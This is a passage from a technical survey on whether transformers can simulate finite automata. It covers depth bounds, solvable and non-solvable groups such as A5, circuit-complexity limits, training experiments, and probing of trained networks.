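The bound on the depth is 3|Q|² log₂|Q| + 7|Q|, or 124 layers for an automaton with four states. With 124 layers, the logarithmic scan could process an input of about 2 × 10³⁷ symbols, and its feedforward blocks would need only dozens of units. So for any input that could exist in practice, the scan needs fewer layers than the theorem's bound for the general constant-depth construction. This bound is for the worst case, and the ring needs only four layers. Theorem 2 is more useful for identifying which automata don't need extra depth for longer inputs than for designing a network.

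It also doesn't provide the cascade, so someone has to search for the right decomposition of each automaton. Related problems are hard in the worst case.

### Two layers for a bounded line

The walk on a bounded line shows how far the general bound can be from the best solution. The line is one of the hardest cases for the standard decomposition, which needs more levels as the line gets longer. But Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues gives a solution with two attention layers for any input length and any number of positions n.

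The difficulty is that walls cancel some of the steps. If the network knew when the walker was last at a wall, and at which one, it could add up the steps since then. Finding that moment seems to require following the whole walk, but Liu and colleagues found a way around this:

1. Compute the running sum of the steps as if there were no walls, with +1 for R and −1 for L.
2. Go back from the current position until the running sums include n different values.
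3. Within that stretch, find the latest position with the highest sum and the latest position with the lowest sum.
4. Take whichever of the two is later. If it has the highest sum, the walker was at the right wall at that time. If it has the lowest sum, the walker was at the left wall.
5. Add the change in the running sum since then to the position of the wall.

If a walker starts at position 1 on a line with four positions and the input is L, R, R, R, R, L, the running sums are −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2. Read backward from the sixth symbol, the last five sums are 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which include four different values. The highest, 3, comes after the fifth symbol, and the lowest, 0, comes earlier, after the second. The walker was therefore at position 4 after the fifth symbol. The sum has fallen by 1 since then, so the walker is now at position 3, which is correct.

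To see why this works, suppose the highest sum comes after the lowest. Between the two, the sum rises by n − 1, the full length of the line. Steps blocked by the left wall can only leave the walker further right than the sum alone would put it, and the right wall blocks only a walker who is already there. Either way, the walker must be at the right wall when the sum reaches its highest value. Afterwards, the sum never exceeds that value and falls by less than n − 1, so no wall blocks any further step. If the lowest sum comes after the highest, the same argument puts the walker at the left wall. Near the start of the input, there may not be n different sums yet, but extra L symbols in front of the input supply the missing ones without moving a walker who starts at the left wall.

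The first attention layer computes the running sums as for parity. The second has 2n − 1 heads. Each head finds the latest position where the sum differs from the current one by a particular amount between −(n − 1) and n − 1. The feedforward block then compares these positions.

This comparison takes more computation than "two layers" suggests. The block has to find the smallest of about n numbers. Ordinary units can do that in a number of internal steps that grows with log n, or in a fixed number of steps with exponential width. The depth and the number of units for this step are both modest only if the block has an extra operation that takes a minimum directly. The first feedforward block also needs a table that grows with T, as it does for parity. Still, the construction is far smaller than the general one, and Liu and colleagues leave open which other automata have solutions like it.

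### Why tracking five objects is different

The 120 reorderings of five objects break down into a counter modulo 2 and a 60-element group called A5. The counter records whether the number of swaps so far is odd. A5 consists of the reorderings made with an even number of swaps. It is simple, meaning it doesn't break down any further, and it isn't a modular counter. A5 is the smallest non-solvable group.

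Five states are enough for a non-solvable semiautomaton. Liu and colleagues write that the smallest has 60, but that is the number of elements in A5, the group that the five-state semiautomaton generates. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses two suitable symbols in a proof. One swaps the objects in places 1 and 2 and swaps those in places 3 and 4. The other moves the object in place 1 to place 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 1. The group they generate can carry an object from any place to any other, and it contains elements of order 2 and 3, so its size is a multiple of 30. A5 has no subgroup with 30 elements, so the two symbols generate all of A5.

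A semiautomaton with these two symbols and five states follows a single object through five places. If a fixed-depth network could do this, five copies running in parallel, one for each starting place, could follow all five objects, so following one is no easier for such a network than following all five. Every semiautomaton with four or fewer states is solvable.

According to Theorem 4, no transformer with fixed depth, width polynomial in T, and O(log T) bits of precision can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton at all sufficiently large lengths, unless TC⁰ = NC¹. TC⁰ and NC¹ are classes of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them, and both allow the number of gates to grow polynomially with the input size.

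- TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth. Their gates can have any number of inputs and can take a majority vote, which makes counting easy.
- NC¹ circuits have a depth that grows with log T. Their AND and OR gates have only two inputs each.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Nobody has proved that NC¹ contains anything more.

The first half of the proof shows that a fixed-depth transformer is no more powerful than a TC⁰ circuit. A number with log T bits has only polynomially many possible values, so a table of polynomial size can replace any arithmetic operation on a few such numbers. The only remaining difficulty is attention's sums over all T positions, which majority gates can compute.

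The second half uses a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. It turns any NC¹ circuit into a sequence of reorderings of five objects whose overall effect gives the circuit's output. The main step is computing AND. Suppose one sequence has the overall effect a if a first condition is true, a second sequence has the effect b if a second condition is true, and each has no effect otherwise. A longer sequence performs the first, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. Everything cancels unless both conditions are true, in which case the overall effect is the reordering "a, b, undo a, undo b", known as a commutator.

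When order doesn't matter, commutators always cancel, so the trick fails. In any other solvable group, it fails after a fixed number of repetitions, because commutators of commutators eventually cancel. In A5, it can be repeated indefinitely. There are reorderings a and b that each move all five objects around in a single cycle, and their commutator does the same, so it can be used at the next level of the circuit. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth k log₂ T gives a sequence of length T^(2k), which is still polynomial. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that every non-solvable group is hard in this sense, not just A5.

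The condition in Theorem 4 means that if a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects, TC⁰ circuits could do everything that NC¹ circuits can.

The theorem doesn't rule out success at any particular length. For example, a 12-layer network has enough depth to run the scan on 4,096 symbols, whatever the automaton. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a shallow network must fail on longer inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* derives an upper limit on how often a circuit of given depth and size can succeed on average, assuming that A5 remains hard for TC⁰ circuits at all large input lengths.

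### Is TC⁰ different from NC¹?

The question appears to have been open as of late November 2026. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) called it a 40-year-old open problem in August, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still assumed that the two classes differ in November. Separating them would require showing that no polynomial number of gates is enough at any fixed depth, and known methods are far from showing this. For circuits with only two layers of threshold gates, which are closely related to majority gates, the best lower bounds had stayed below a quadratic number of gates for a decade before *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on them in March.

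That is now weaker evidence that the question will stay open. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about circuits that add and multiply, on the same day in November. Those proofs don't settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, but they make a sudden answer easier to imagine. Proving that the classes differ would make Theorem 4 unconditional, while proving that they are the same would remove the only known reason to think that five objects need extra depth.

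### Precision and the type of attention

Both theorems allow precision to grow with log T. A transformer that uses the same number of bits for every input length can do much less. The flip-flop network, for example, uses the number j/T to tell positions apart, and a fixed number of bits can represent only a fixed number of positions. The counter has a similar problem, since a weight of 1/(2T) rounds to zero when T is large enough.

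*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* collects results for several combinations of precision and attention. With softmax attention and fixed precision, a fixed number of layers can simulate exactly the r-trivial automata. A head can detect whether a certain symbol has occurred, but it can't reliably find the latest of many writes. This result depends on the details of the arithmetic. If the computer adds floating-point numbers from left to right in the standard way, rounding at each step, a fixed-precision transformer can simulate some automata that are aperiodic but not r-trivial.

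An intermediate model keeps precision fixed everywhere except inside the attention sum. Such transformers can simulate some but not all aperiodic automata. They can't simulate the flip-flop, because C-RASP, a small programming language equivalent to this model, can't express it.

Theorists also study hard attention, which ignores every position except those with the highest score. If a head must choose a single position, the network can't compute parity, because it has no way to count. Yang and colleagues summarise work showing that such transformers can recognise only aperiodic languages, which are the sets of strings that aperiodic automata recognise. If ties always go to the leftmost position, only the r-trivial languages remain. This excludes the flip-flop, because its answer depends on the newest write and the leftmost write is the oldest.

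Averaging hard attention spreads its weight equally over all the positions that tie for the highest score, so it can find a single position when only one has the highest score and count when many tie. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, fixed-depth transformers with this attention and precision that grows with log T can simulate exactly the solvable automata. The proof builds a Krohn–Rhodes cascade from one-layer flip-flops and the eight-layer counters described above, and the depth of the cascade is the sum of the depths of its components.

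| Attention | Precision | Automata that a fixed number of layers can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed | r-trivial; some others under certain rounding rules |
| Softmax | Fixed, except in the attention sum | Some of the aperiodic ones |
| Hard, one position | Log T | At most aperiodic; r-trivial if ties go left |
| Averaging hard | Log T | Exactly the solvable ones* |
| Softmax, one network for all lengths | Log T | At most the solvable ones*; exact class unknown |
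| Softmax, one network per length | Log T | Exactly the solvable ones* |

*If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

The last two rows differ because Theorem 2 allows a new network for each length, with a larger table and sharper attention. The result for averaging hard attention needs only one network for all lengths, but no real transformer uses that kind of attention. No one yet knows whether a single softmax network can simulate all the solvable automata.

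Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so the first row most closely matches a real transformer on inputs of unlimited length. But log₂ T is only about 20 for a million symbols, so precision alone does not rule out the larger classes at the lengths people use in practice.

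## Do transformers learn shortcuts from ordinary training?

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error on examples. Liu and colleagues showed that it can find shortcuts for inputs of 100 symbols, as long as training supplies the correct state at every position. However, typical runs were often much worse than the best ones. Later work also shows that transformers need far more data than recurrent networks to learn to simulate automata.

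### Nineteen automata at length 100

Liu and colleagues trained transformers modelled on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to simulate 19 semiautomata. Nine were single modular counters or several side by side, and two were rings like the one in the previous section. Four tracked either all reorderings (S4 and S5) or only the even ones (A4 and A5) of four or five objects. The others were the quaternion group, bounded lines with four and nine positions, and a stack of nested brackets.

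The networks had 1 to 16 layers, with eight heads per layer and 512 numbers per position. At each position, the network assigned a probability to every state and was trained to give the correct one a high probability. Every batch consisted of new random sequences. Each run used between 600,000 and 5 million sequences, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives a maximum of one million). Liu and colleagues trained 20 networks for each automaton and depth and tested them on 2,048 new sequences.

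Memorization can't explain good results on this test, because there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences and a test sequence almost certainly didn't appear in training. On parity, a few million training sequences cover most of the million possible 20-bit prefixes, so a network that only memorized them could get roughly the first 20 positions right but would do no better than chance after that.

For all 19 automata, the best run got more than 99 per cent of states right at some depth. The table gives the accuracy of the best and median runs for seven of them.

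| Automaton (states) | 2 layers | 7 layers | 13 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded line (9) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity (2) | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 84.8 | 100 / 90.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Quaternion group (8) | 49.2 / 45.8 | 100 / 84.7 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.4 |
| A4 (12) | 35.4 / 30.4 | 90.9 / 60.0 | 99.7 / 88.2 | 100 / 98.5 |
| S4 (24) | 17.6 / 15.1 | 50.8 / 36.6 | 99.9 / 91.0 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
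| A5 (60) | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S5 (120) | 11.8 / 11.0 | 32.8 / 29.4 | 99.3 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

*Percentage of states correct, best run / median run.*

The bounded line needed only two layers, the same as the number of attention layers in Theorem 3's construction. At the other extreme, S5 first passed 99 per cent at 13 layers in the best run and at 16 in the median run. The quaternion group also needed more layers than the ring with four places, which has the same number of states. This fits the theory, where the quaternion group needs a wider construction.

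### Unstable training

Parity has a one-layer solution, but the median run didn't reach 99 per cent accuracy until the network had 16 layers. Runs with identical settings but different random starting weights gave very different results. Accuracy sometimes fell for long stretches before a run succeeded, and some successful runs got worse with further training.

More layers didn't always help. With three parity bits to track at once, the best run scored 100 per cent with five layers but only 80.6 per cent with 16, where the median was 48.4 per cent. There is also no obvious pattern in which counters are difficult. With four layers, the median run scored 99.5 per cent when counting modulo 5 and 99.7 per cent modulo 7, but only 64.2 per cent modulo 4 and 59.6 per cent modulo 6.

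Liu and colleagues tried several remedies. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, helped with the rings and the quaternion group but hurt on the brackets and the bounded lines. They also had some success with sequences longer than 100 symbols for most of the automata, but training became too unstable and required too much computation to continue.

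*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports the best of 20 runs as its main result because the experiments were meant to test whether training can find a shortcut at all, and one success is enough to show that it can. The median is a better guide for someone who trains a single network.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

A network that gets 99 per cent of states right can still make errors in most sequences. If errors were independent, only 37 per cent of 100-symbol sequences would be entirely correct (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Errors probably cluster at later positions, which would leave more sequences entirely correct, but the published averages don't show where they occur. Low scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. With eight layers, the best S5 run got 51.8 per cent of states right, but a network that was perfect on the first half of each sequence and guessed on the second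 half would score about the same.

Transformers also learned A5 with fewer layers than A4 or S4, although in theory A5 should be harder because it is non-solvable and the other two are solvable. The best run reached 100 per cent on A5 with seven layers, while A4 needed ten layers to pass 99 per cent and S4 needed 13. Any network that simulates A5 exactly can also simulate A4, because the two input symbols for A4 are among the three for A5. The seven-layer networks that fell short on A4 must therefore have failed because of training, not because they had too few layers.

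Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels may be responsible. A label that identifies one of 60 states gives a network more information than a label that identifies one of 12, and the experiment didn't control for this. The number of input symbols also varied, with three for A5 and eight for S4 and S5.

The choice of input symbols may greatly affect how many layers a transformer needs to learn A5. Merrill and Sabharwal used all 60 reorderings as input symbols when they trained transformers on A5, and their fitted line gives about 16 layers for 100 symbols, compared with seven here. Their training sequences were also longer, so the choice of symbols may not explain the whole difference, but the depth needed for A5 clearly depends on the details of the training task.

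Nor can anyone tell from a single input length whether the depth would have to grow on longer inputs. At length 100, a network with 13 layers has room for either the logarithmic scan or the fixed-depth construction for S4. Experiments at several lengths are more informative, and Brösamle and Eckstein read Merrill and Sabharwal's results as a sign that training may really need logarithmic depth on some automata. (Which algorithms the trained networks use is the subject of the next section.)

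### Training with less information about the state

In most practical settings, nobody labels the true state after every symbol. Liu and colleagues therefore made the task harder in two ways.

First, they showed the network only a function of the state. On the bounded line, for example, the label said only whether the walker was at a wall. Sequences had 40 symbols, and the networks had 16 layers for S5 and eight for the other tasks. The best of 25 runs did nearly as well as with full labels:

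- 100 per cent on whether a walker on a nine-position line is at a wall
- 100 per cent on the place of a token on a ring, with its direction hidden
- 99.9 per cent on whether a counter modulo 4 is at zero (always answering "no" would score about 75 per cent)
- 99.6 per cent on one of the five digits that describe the S5 state

An LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used type of recurrent network, scored 100 per cent on all of them.

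In the second variation, each label gave the full state, but each of the 100 positions was labeled only with a certain probability during training. The LSTM stayed accurate however rare the labels were. The transformer also handled rare labels well on parity, but its accuracy dropped sharply on S5. The same weights solve the task whether labels are rare or common, so this failure must come from training.

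### Why earlier experiments looked worse

Two years before these results, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, concluded that transformers struggle even with simple regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata recognise. On parity, their transformers got 68.7 per cent of strings right at the lengths used in training (up to 50 symbols) and none at lengths 51 to 100, while LSTMs got every string right in both ranges.

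Their networks were much smaller, with at most four layers, four heads and 32 numbers per position, and they trained on 10,000 strings instead of millions. The scoring was also stricter, since a string counted as correct only if the network was right at every step. If errors were independent, a network that was right at 98.5 per cent of steps would get about 68.5 per cent of 25-symbol strings completely right. So part of the gap between the two studies' results comes from the difference in scoring.

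Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a network without positional encodings can't recognise parity, because on a string of all 1s it receives the same average at every position and must always give the same answer. Their own networks without positional encodings scored zero, but Liu and colleagues trained one that got some random sequences completely right, perhaps because it was larger. This is consistent with the proof, since random sequences almost never consist entirely of 1s.

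Delétang and colleagues also came to a negative conclusion about regular languages in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). Liu and colleagues point out that those experiments tested something close to length generalization, where their own transformers failed too.

### How much data it takes

Liu and colleagues gave their networks as many new sequences as the networks needed. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) instead measures the smallest training set that brings a network's error on new sequences close to zero. The main task was addition modulo m, which is parity when m = 2. For each setting, the researchers trained networks with three learning rates and five random starts, and counted a training set as large enough if any of the 15 runs succeeded. Finding the smallest sets took more than 200,000 training runs. The transformer had six layers, and the recurrent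 networks had one.

The table gives the number of sequences needed when training supplied the correct state at every position, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiment.

| Task | Network | Lengths in training | L = 5 | L = 20 | L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | Only L | 16 | 644 | 1,200 |
| Parity | Transformer | 2 to L | 27 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Parity | LSTM | 2 to L | 4 | 2 | 2 |
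| Modulo 5 | Transformer | Only L | 528 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| Modulo 5 | Transformer | 2 to L | 671 | 2 million | Not learned |
| Modulo 5 | LSTM | 2 to L | 153 | 80 | 47 |

The transformer needed more training sequences as they got longer, while the LSTM needed fewer, since a longer sequence contains more examples of the same update. More states made training harder for both networks. At a fixed length of 20, the transformer needed 85,300 sequences for addition modulo 20 and didn't learn addition modulo 50, while the LSTM needed 652 for modulo 20 and 21,900 for modulo 100.

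The increase from 9,200 to 2 million sequences is hard to explain. A transformer's output at position 5 can't depend on later symbols, so a labelled sequence of 20 symbols already contains all the shorter problems. With mixed lengths, only one sequence in 19 reaches position 20, so the last positions get fewer examples. But that would explain an increase of only about 19 times, and the actual increase was more than 200 times.

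The paper's explanation is that transformers don't reuse what they learn at one length for other lengths. To measure this, the researchers compared one network trained on all lengths from 2 to L with separate networks for each length. If Nₙ is the number of sequences needed for length n alone, the sharing factor is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N_joint is the number needed for all lengths together. A value well above 1 means that practice at one length helps with the others. For addition modulo 5, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every training format. The lowest value was 0.28, when the network wrote out all the intermediate sums after reading the input. A single network for all lengths then needed about 3.6 times as much data as all the separate networks combined. Recurrent networks had factors far above 1, except in that format. The S5 task showed the same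 pattern.

The sharing factor is indirect evidence about what a network has learned, because it measures only how much data training needs. Two lengths could interfere with each other during training even if the final network handled both the same way.

When training supplied only the final answer, the difference between the architectures was even larger. The transformer never learned parity for strings of exactly 20 bits, although the largest training set contained nearly all of the roughly one million possible strings, while the LSTM needed 252 strings. Liu and colleagues' transformers had performed well on parity with rare labels, but they were larger, and the standard for success was less strict.

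### What theory explains about training

Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* that some automata are very hard to learn from final states alone. They study learners that can request approximate averages over the data but never see individual examples. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent with large batches or imprecise gradients has the same power as such a learner.

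In their construction, each input symbol either swaps two particular states or does nothing, and coin flips decide which. This gives a family of N! automata with N states. On a random input of length T, the probability that two of them end in the same state is typically within

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵀ

of 1/N, which is the probability for two random guesses. For five states and 100 symbols, this difference is less than 0.00003. The averages therefore contain almost no information about which automaton produced the data, and a learner needs either an enormous number of questions or extremely accurate answers.

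The result is about the worst case, and it requires an alphabet that grows faster than N³. It also doesn't apply when the training data include every state, because each step then gives a state, a symbol and the next state, which is one entry of the transition table. This helps explain why dense labels matter so much in the experiments, but not why LSTMs do better than transformers when dense labels aren't available.

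Other work proves that gradient descent succeeds, but only for much simpler tasks and networks. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) study the task of detecting whether a particular symbol occurs anywhere in a string of any length. Their network, which has one attention head and a linear output layer, has to learn to attend to the right symbol and to give it a high value in the output.

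Success depends on the order of training. Taking one training step on the output layer, then one on the attention, and then training the output layer further solves the task. Training only one of the two parts fails for some target symbols, and so does starting with the attention. One difficulty is that if the output layer treats all symbols the same, moving attention between them doesn't change the output, so there is no error signal to guide the attention. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both parts together, the output layer also began to single out the right symbol before the attention did.

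Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, analyse a similar one-layer network trained to decide whether the first and last symbols of a string are the same. In the first phase of training, the attention and output layers both change quickly until the attention output separates the two kinds of string. The attention then stays almost fixed while the output layer keeps growing, and the error falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. This network can't compute parity in one pass because it has no nonlinear feedforward block to take the remainder modulo 2, but it can compute parity by writing out intermediate results.

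For groups, the theory so far concerns feedforward networks without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that when a two-layer network learns to combine two group elements, each neuron specialises in one irreducible representation, a basic building block for writing the group as matrices. For a modular counter, these building blocks are waves of different frequencies. *Sequential Group Composition* extends this kind of analysis to longer sequences. It finds that a shallow feedforward network's width must grow exponentially with the sequence length, while a recurrent network can combine elements one at a time with a fixed width. None of these proofs covers a transformer with several attention layers, so it is still unexplained how gradient descent finds a 13-layer solution for S5.

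## Which algorithms do the trained networks use?

A trained network's accuracy can't be used to determine which algorithm it uses, because all correct algorithms give the same output. A network that follows a ball under three cups could use the four-layer counting method or the associative scan and name the same cup. Its mistakes provide a little more evidence, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. The best evidence comes from inside the network, because the algorithms differ in how many layers they need to produce a given piece of information.

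### Four candidates

Li and colleagues first worked out what four possible algorithms would look like inside a transformer. They then examined the internals of transformers that track the order of three or five objects.

| Algorithm | States available after layer l | Parity available |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | About the first l | Together with the state |
| All at once | None at first, then all of them | At all positions after a few layers |
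| Associative scan | The first 2^l | Together with the state |
| Parity first, then scan | The first 2^l | At all positions after a few layers |

After five layers, a step-by-step network would have computed about five states, and a scan would have computed 32. The all-at-once algorithm is possible for three objects, but not for five unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Li and colleagues added the parity-first algorithm, which they had not seen proposed before, because it helps explain what they found in trained networks.

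Parity here refers to swaps. Any reordering is a series of swaps of two objects, and it always takes either an odd or an even number of them. With three objects, the reorderings 132, 213 and 321 are odd, while 123, 231 and 312 are even. To find the parity of the current order, a network only has to count the odd reorderings so far. This immediately rules out half of the possible orders, as in this example, which starts from ABC:

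| Symbol | Odd reorderings so far | Orders still possible | Orders ruled out | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 1 | BAC, ACB, CBA | ABC, BCA, CAB | BAC |
| 231 | 1 | BAC, ACB, CBA | ABC, BCA, CAB | CBA |
| 132 | 2 | ABC, BCA, CAB | BAC, ACB, CBA | CAB |
| 321 | 3 | BAC, ACB, CBA | ABC, BCA, CAB | BAC |

With three objects, a network that computes only the parity and picks at random among the orders with that parity is right a third of the time. With five objects, 60 of the 120 orders have that parity, so the same method is right only once in 60 times. The parity heuristic therefore leaves much more for the scan to compute, namely the whole A5 part of the task.

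### Probing and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished network. Li and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict the current order from the vector at the last position, and another to predict its parity. Their probes are linear, so they can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the vector. If a probe succeeds at layer 4 but not at layer 3, the information becomes easy to read at layer 4.

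A linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. For example, a network might represent the six orders of three objects as the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even orders alternating. Each corner then determines whether the order is odd or even, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones. A probe can also find information that the network never uses.

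Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Li and colleagues ran a network on an original input and on a copy with a different first symbol, which leads to a different final order. They then ran the copy again, but at one layer they overwrote the vectors at positions 1 to t with those from the original run. The score for the patch is

(D_patched − D_copy) / (D_original − D_copy),

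where D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the copy's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

The number of positions the patch must cover depends on the algorithm. In a scan over eight symbols, the first symbol's effect reaches the last position through positions 2 and 4. The patch therefore needs to cover only position 1 before the first layer, positions 1 and 2 after it, positions 1 to 4 after the second layer, and all eight after the third. In a step-by-step network, the patch needs to cover only one more position after each layer. In an all-at-once network, a short patch works until the last position has gathered its information, and after that the patch must cover the whole input.

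The parity-first algorithm should behave like a scan if the new first symbol has the same parity as the old one. If the parity differs, a patch in some range of middle layers should fail to correct the parity but still correct the rest. The network should then output an order with the wrong parity.

### What Li and colleagues found

Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. For each task, they generated a million different sequences of 100 reorderings. They fine-tuned the model for 20 passes on 90 per cent of these, training it to predict the correct order after each reordering, and kept the rest for analysis. They also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some from scratch.

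For both three and five objects, the patching results fell into two broad groups, one matching the associative scan and the other matching the parity-first algorithm. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different groups. The probes agreed with the patching in every case. In both groups, the accuracy of the probe for the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth. The parity probe succeeded much earlier in parity-first networks, but in scan networks it succeeded only at the last layer or not at all.

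For three objects, the probes show the two stages of the parity-first algorithm clearly. Around the second layer, they gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if only the parity is known. Near the last layer, the vectors for the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the three odd orders on one triangular face and the three even orders on the other. The pairing of odd and even orders across the two faces varied between runs. With five objects, a three-dimensional view showed four clusters that depended on the first object's position, but much of the remaining detail did not fit into three dimensions.

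Li and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step or all-at-once algorithms. Twelve layers are far too few to run the step-by-step algorithm on 100 symbols, so its absence is unsurprising. The absence of the all-at-once algorithm is more interesting, because in theory it needs only a few layers for three objects. The trained networks instead combined longer and longer blocks.

The attention maps provided further evidence, as some heads in the early layers of parity-first networks attended almost exclusively to odd reorderings. To measure this, Li and colleagues calculated the share of sequence lengths at which a head gave significantly more attention to odd reorderings than to even ones.

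| Task | Algorithm | Three highest scores among all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects | Parity first | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% |
| Three objects | Scan | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% |
| Five objects | Parity first | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% |
| Five objects | Scan | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% |

In the scan networks, the strongest attention links instead formed a rough tree, with wider gaps between linked positions in later layers. The tree also had redundant and crossing branches, possibly because several trees for different positions overlapped.

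This evidence makes a scan of some kind likely, but Li and colleagues point out that although a network using one of these algorithms must show its signature, a different algorithm could show it too. The signatures also don't distinguish one general scan from a separate scan for each input length, which the transformers' low sharing factors suggested was possible.

### Which algorithm is more robust?

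The networks were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell quickly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98 per cent, separately for the full order and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in scan networks, but parity-first networks kept the parity correct on longer sequences than the full order. Scan networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-first networks, and tended to learn faster and reach a lower final error.

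The second stage of the parity-first algorithm is harder than the first. The parities of two neighbouring blocks are enough to compute the parity of the combined block, but the remaining information can't be combined on its own. No matter how a network groups the six orders of three objects into pairs, the pairs for two blocks don't determine the pair for the combined block, so the network has to use the parity again at every step. Li and colleagues suspect that trained networks do this in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorization.

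The difference also showed up when the training sequences gradually got longer. All five networks in this experiment mastered sequences of 25 symbols. The two that learned the scan could then handle 50 symbols, but the three that learned the parity-first algorithm could not.

### What decides between them

Parity-first networks learn the parity for all 100 positions before they learn the full order. Scan networks learn both together, first for short sequences and then for longer ones. Li and colleagues could therefore classify networks from their errors after only 10,000 training steps.

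Which algorithm a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the scan if they were pretrained on text and the parity-first algorithm if they were trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues could also steer the choice with an extra stage of training:

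- Networks that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-first algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise preferred the scan.
- Networks that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents always went on to learn the scan. In these documents, certain reorderings tended to occur together, like words on the same topic. A second set of topics had the same effect.
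- Predicting the next symbol in completely random sequences made no difference.
- Starting with short sequences made no clear difference either.

It makes sense that training on parity encourages a parity heuristic. It is less clear why training on the artificial documents leads to the scan, since those documents contain no information about the order of the objects.

A theoretical result may explain why some networks learn parity first. *Sequential Group Composition* proves that two-layer feedforward networks that start from very small weights learn a group one irreducible representation at a time. Parity is one of these representations for permutations of both three and five objects. But the order depends on how the input encodes the group elements, and the proof doesn't cover attention.

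### Attention on the bounded line

Liu and colleagues examined the attention maps of a four-layer transformer that had learned to follow a walker on a line with nine positions. In the first layer, attention was spread evenly over all earlier symbols, which is how their two-layer construction computes the running sum of the steps. In the fourth layer, some heads focused on moments when the walker was at the left wall, and others on moments when it was at the right wall. Later positions did not attend to anything before those moments. This is what one would expect if reaching a wall lets the network ignore the earlier steps.

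However, the trained network can't be an exact copy of the construction, because the construction needs 17 heads in its second layer for nine positions and the trained network had only eight per layer. The heads also function differently. In the construction, the feedforward block identifies the walls, whereas the trained network's heads seem to attend directly to them, so the middle layers may already have computed where the walls were.

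Liu and colleagues write in one caption that the construction "agrees with the solutions found in practice", but in the main text they say they do not claim that trained networks use the same implementations as their proofs, and they describe the maps as a preliminary exploration. They could interpret only a few simple models, and they didn't test whether changing the attention of the wall-finding heads would change the network's answers.

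### Can attention maps mislead?

A year later, that paper's first author, Bingbin Liu, co-wrote a critique of this kind of evidence, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. Their strings had two types of brackets, nested up to four levels deep, and the network had to predict the type of a closing bracket. The obvious method is to look back to the most recent unmatched open bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that seemed to do this.

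Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on new strings like those in training, but most did not show the expected attention pattern. To measure how much the networks varied, they added up the squared differences between two networks' attention maps on the same 16 brackets. Across 40 random starts, the average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them. Random attention maps gave 2.85, so the networks' maps differed nearly as much as random ones, even though their accuracy was almost the same.

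The bracket task puts few constraints on attention. A matched pair of brackets must not affect later predictions, because otherwise a long series of matched pairs would outweigh the brackets that are still open. For a restricted type of two-layer network, Wen and colleagues prove that perfect prediction at every length requires the effects of the two brackets in each pair to cancel out. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention. When Wen and colleagues forced attention to be uniform, trained networks still got more than 99 per cent of predictions right.

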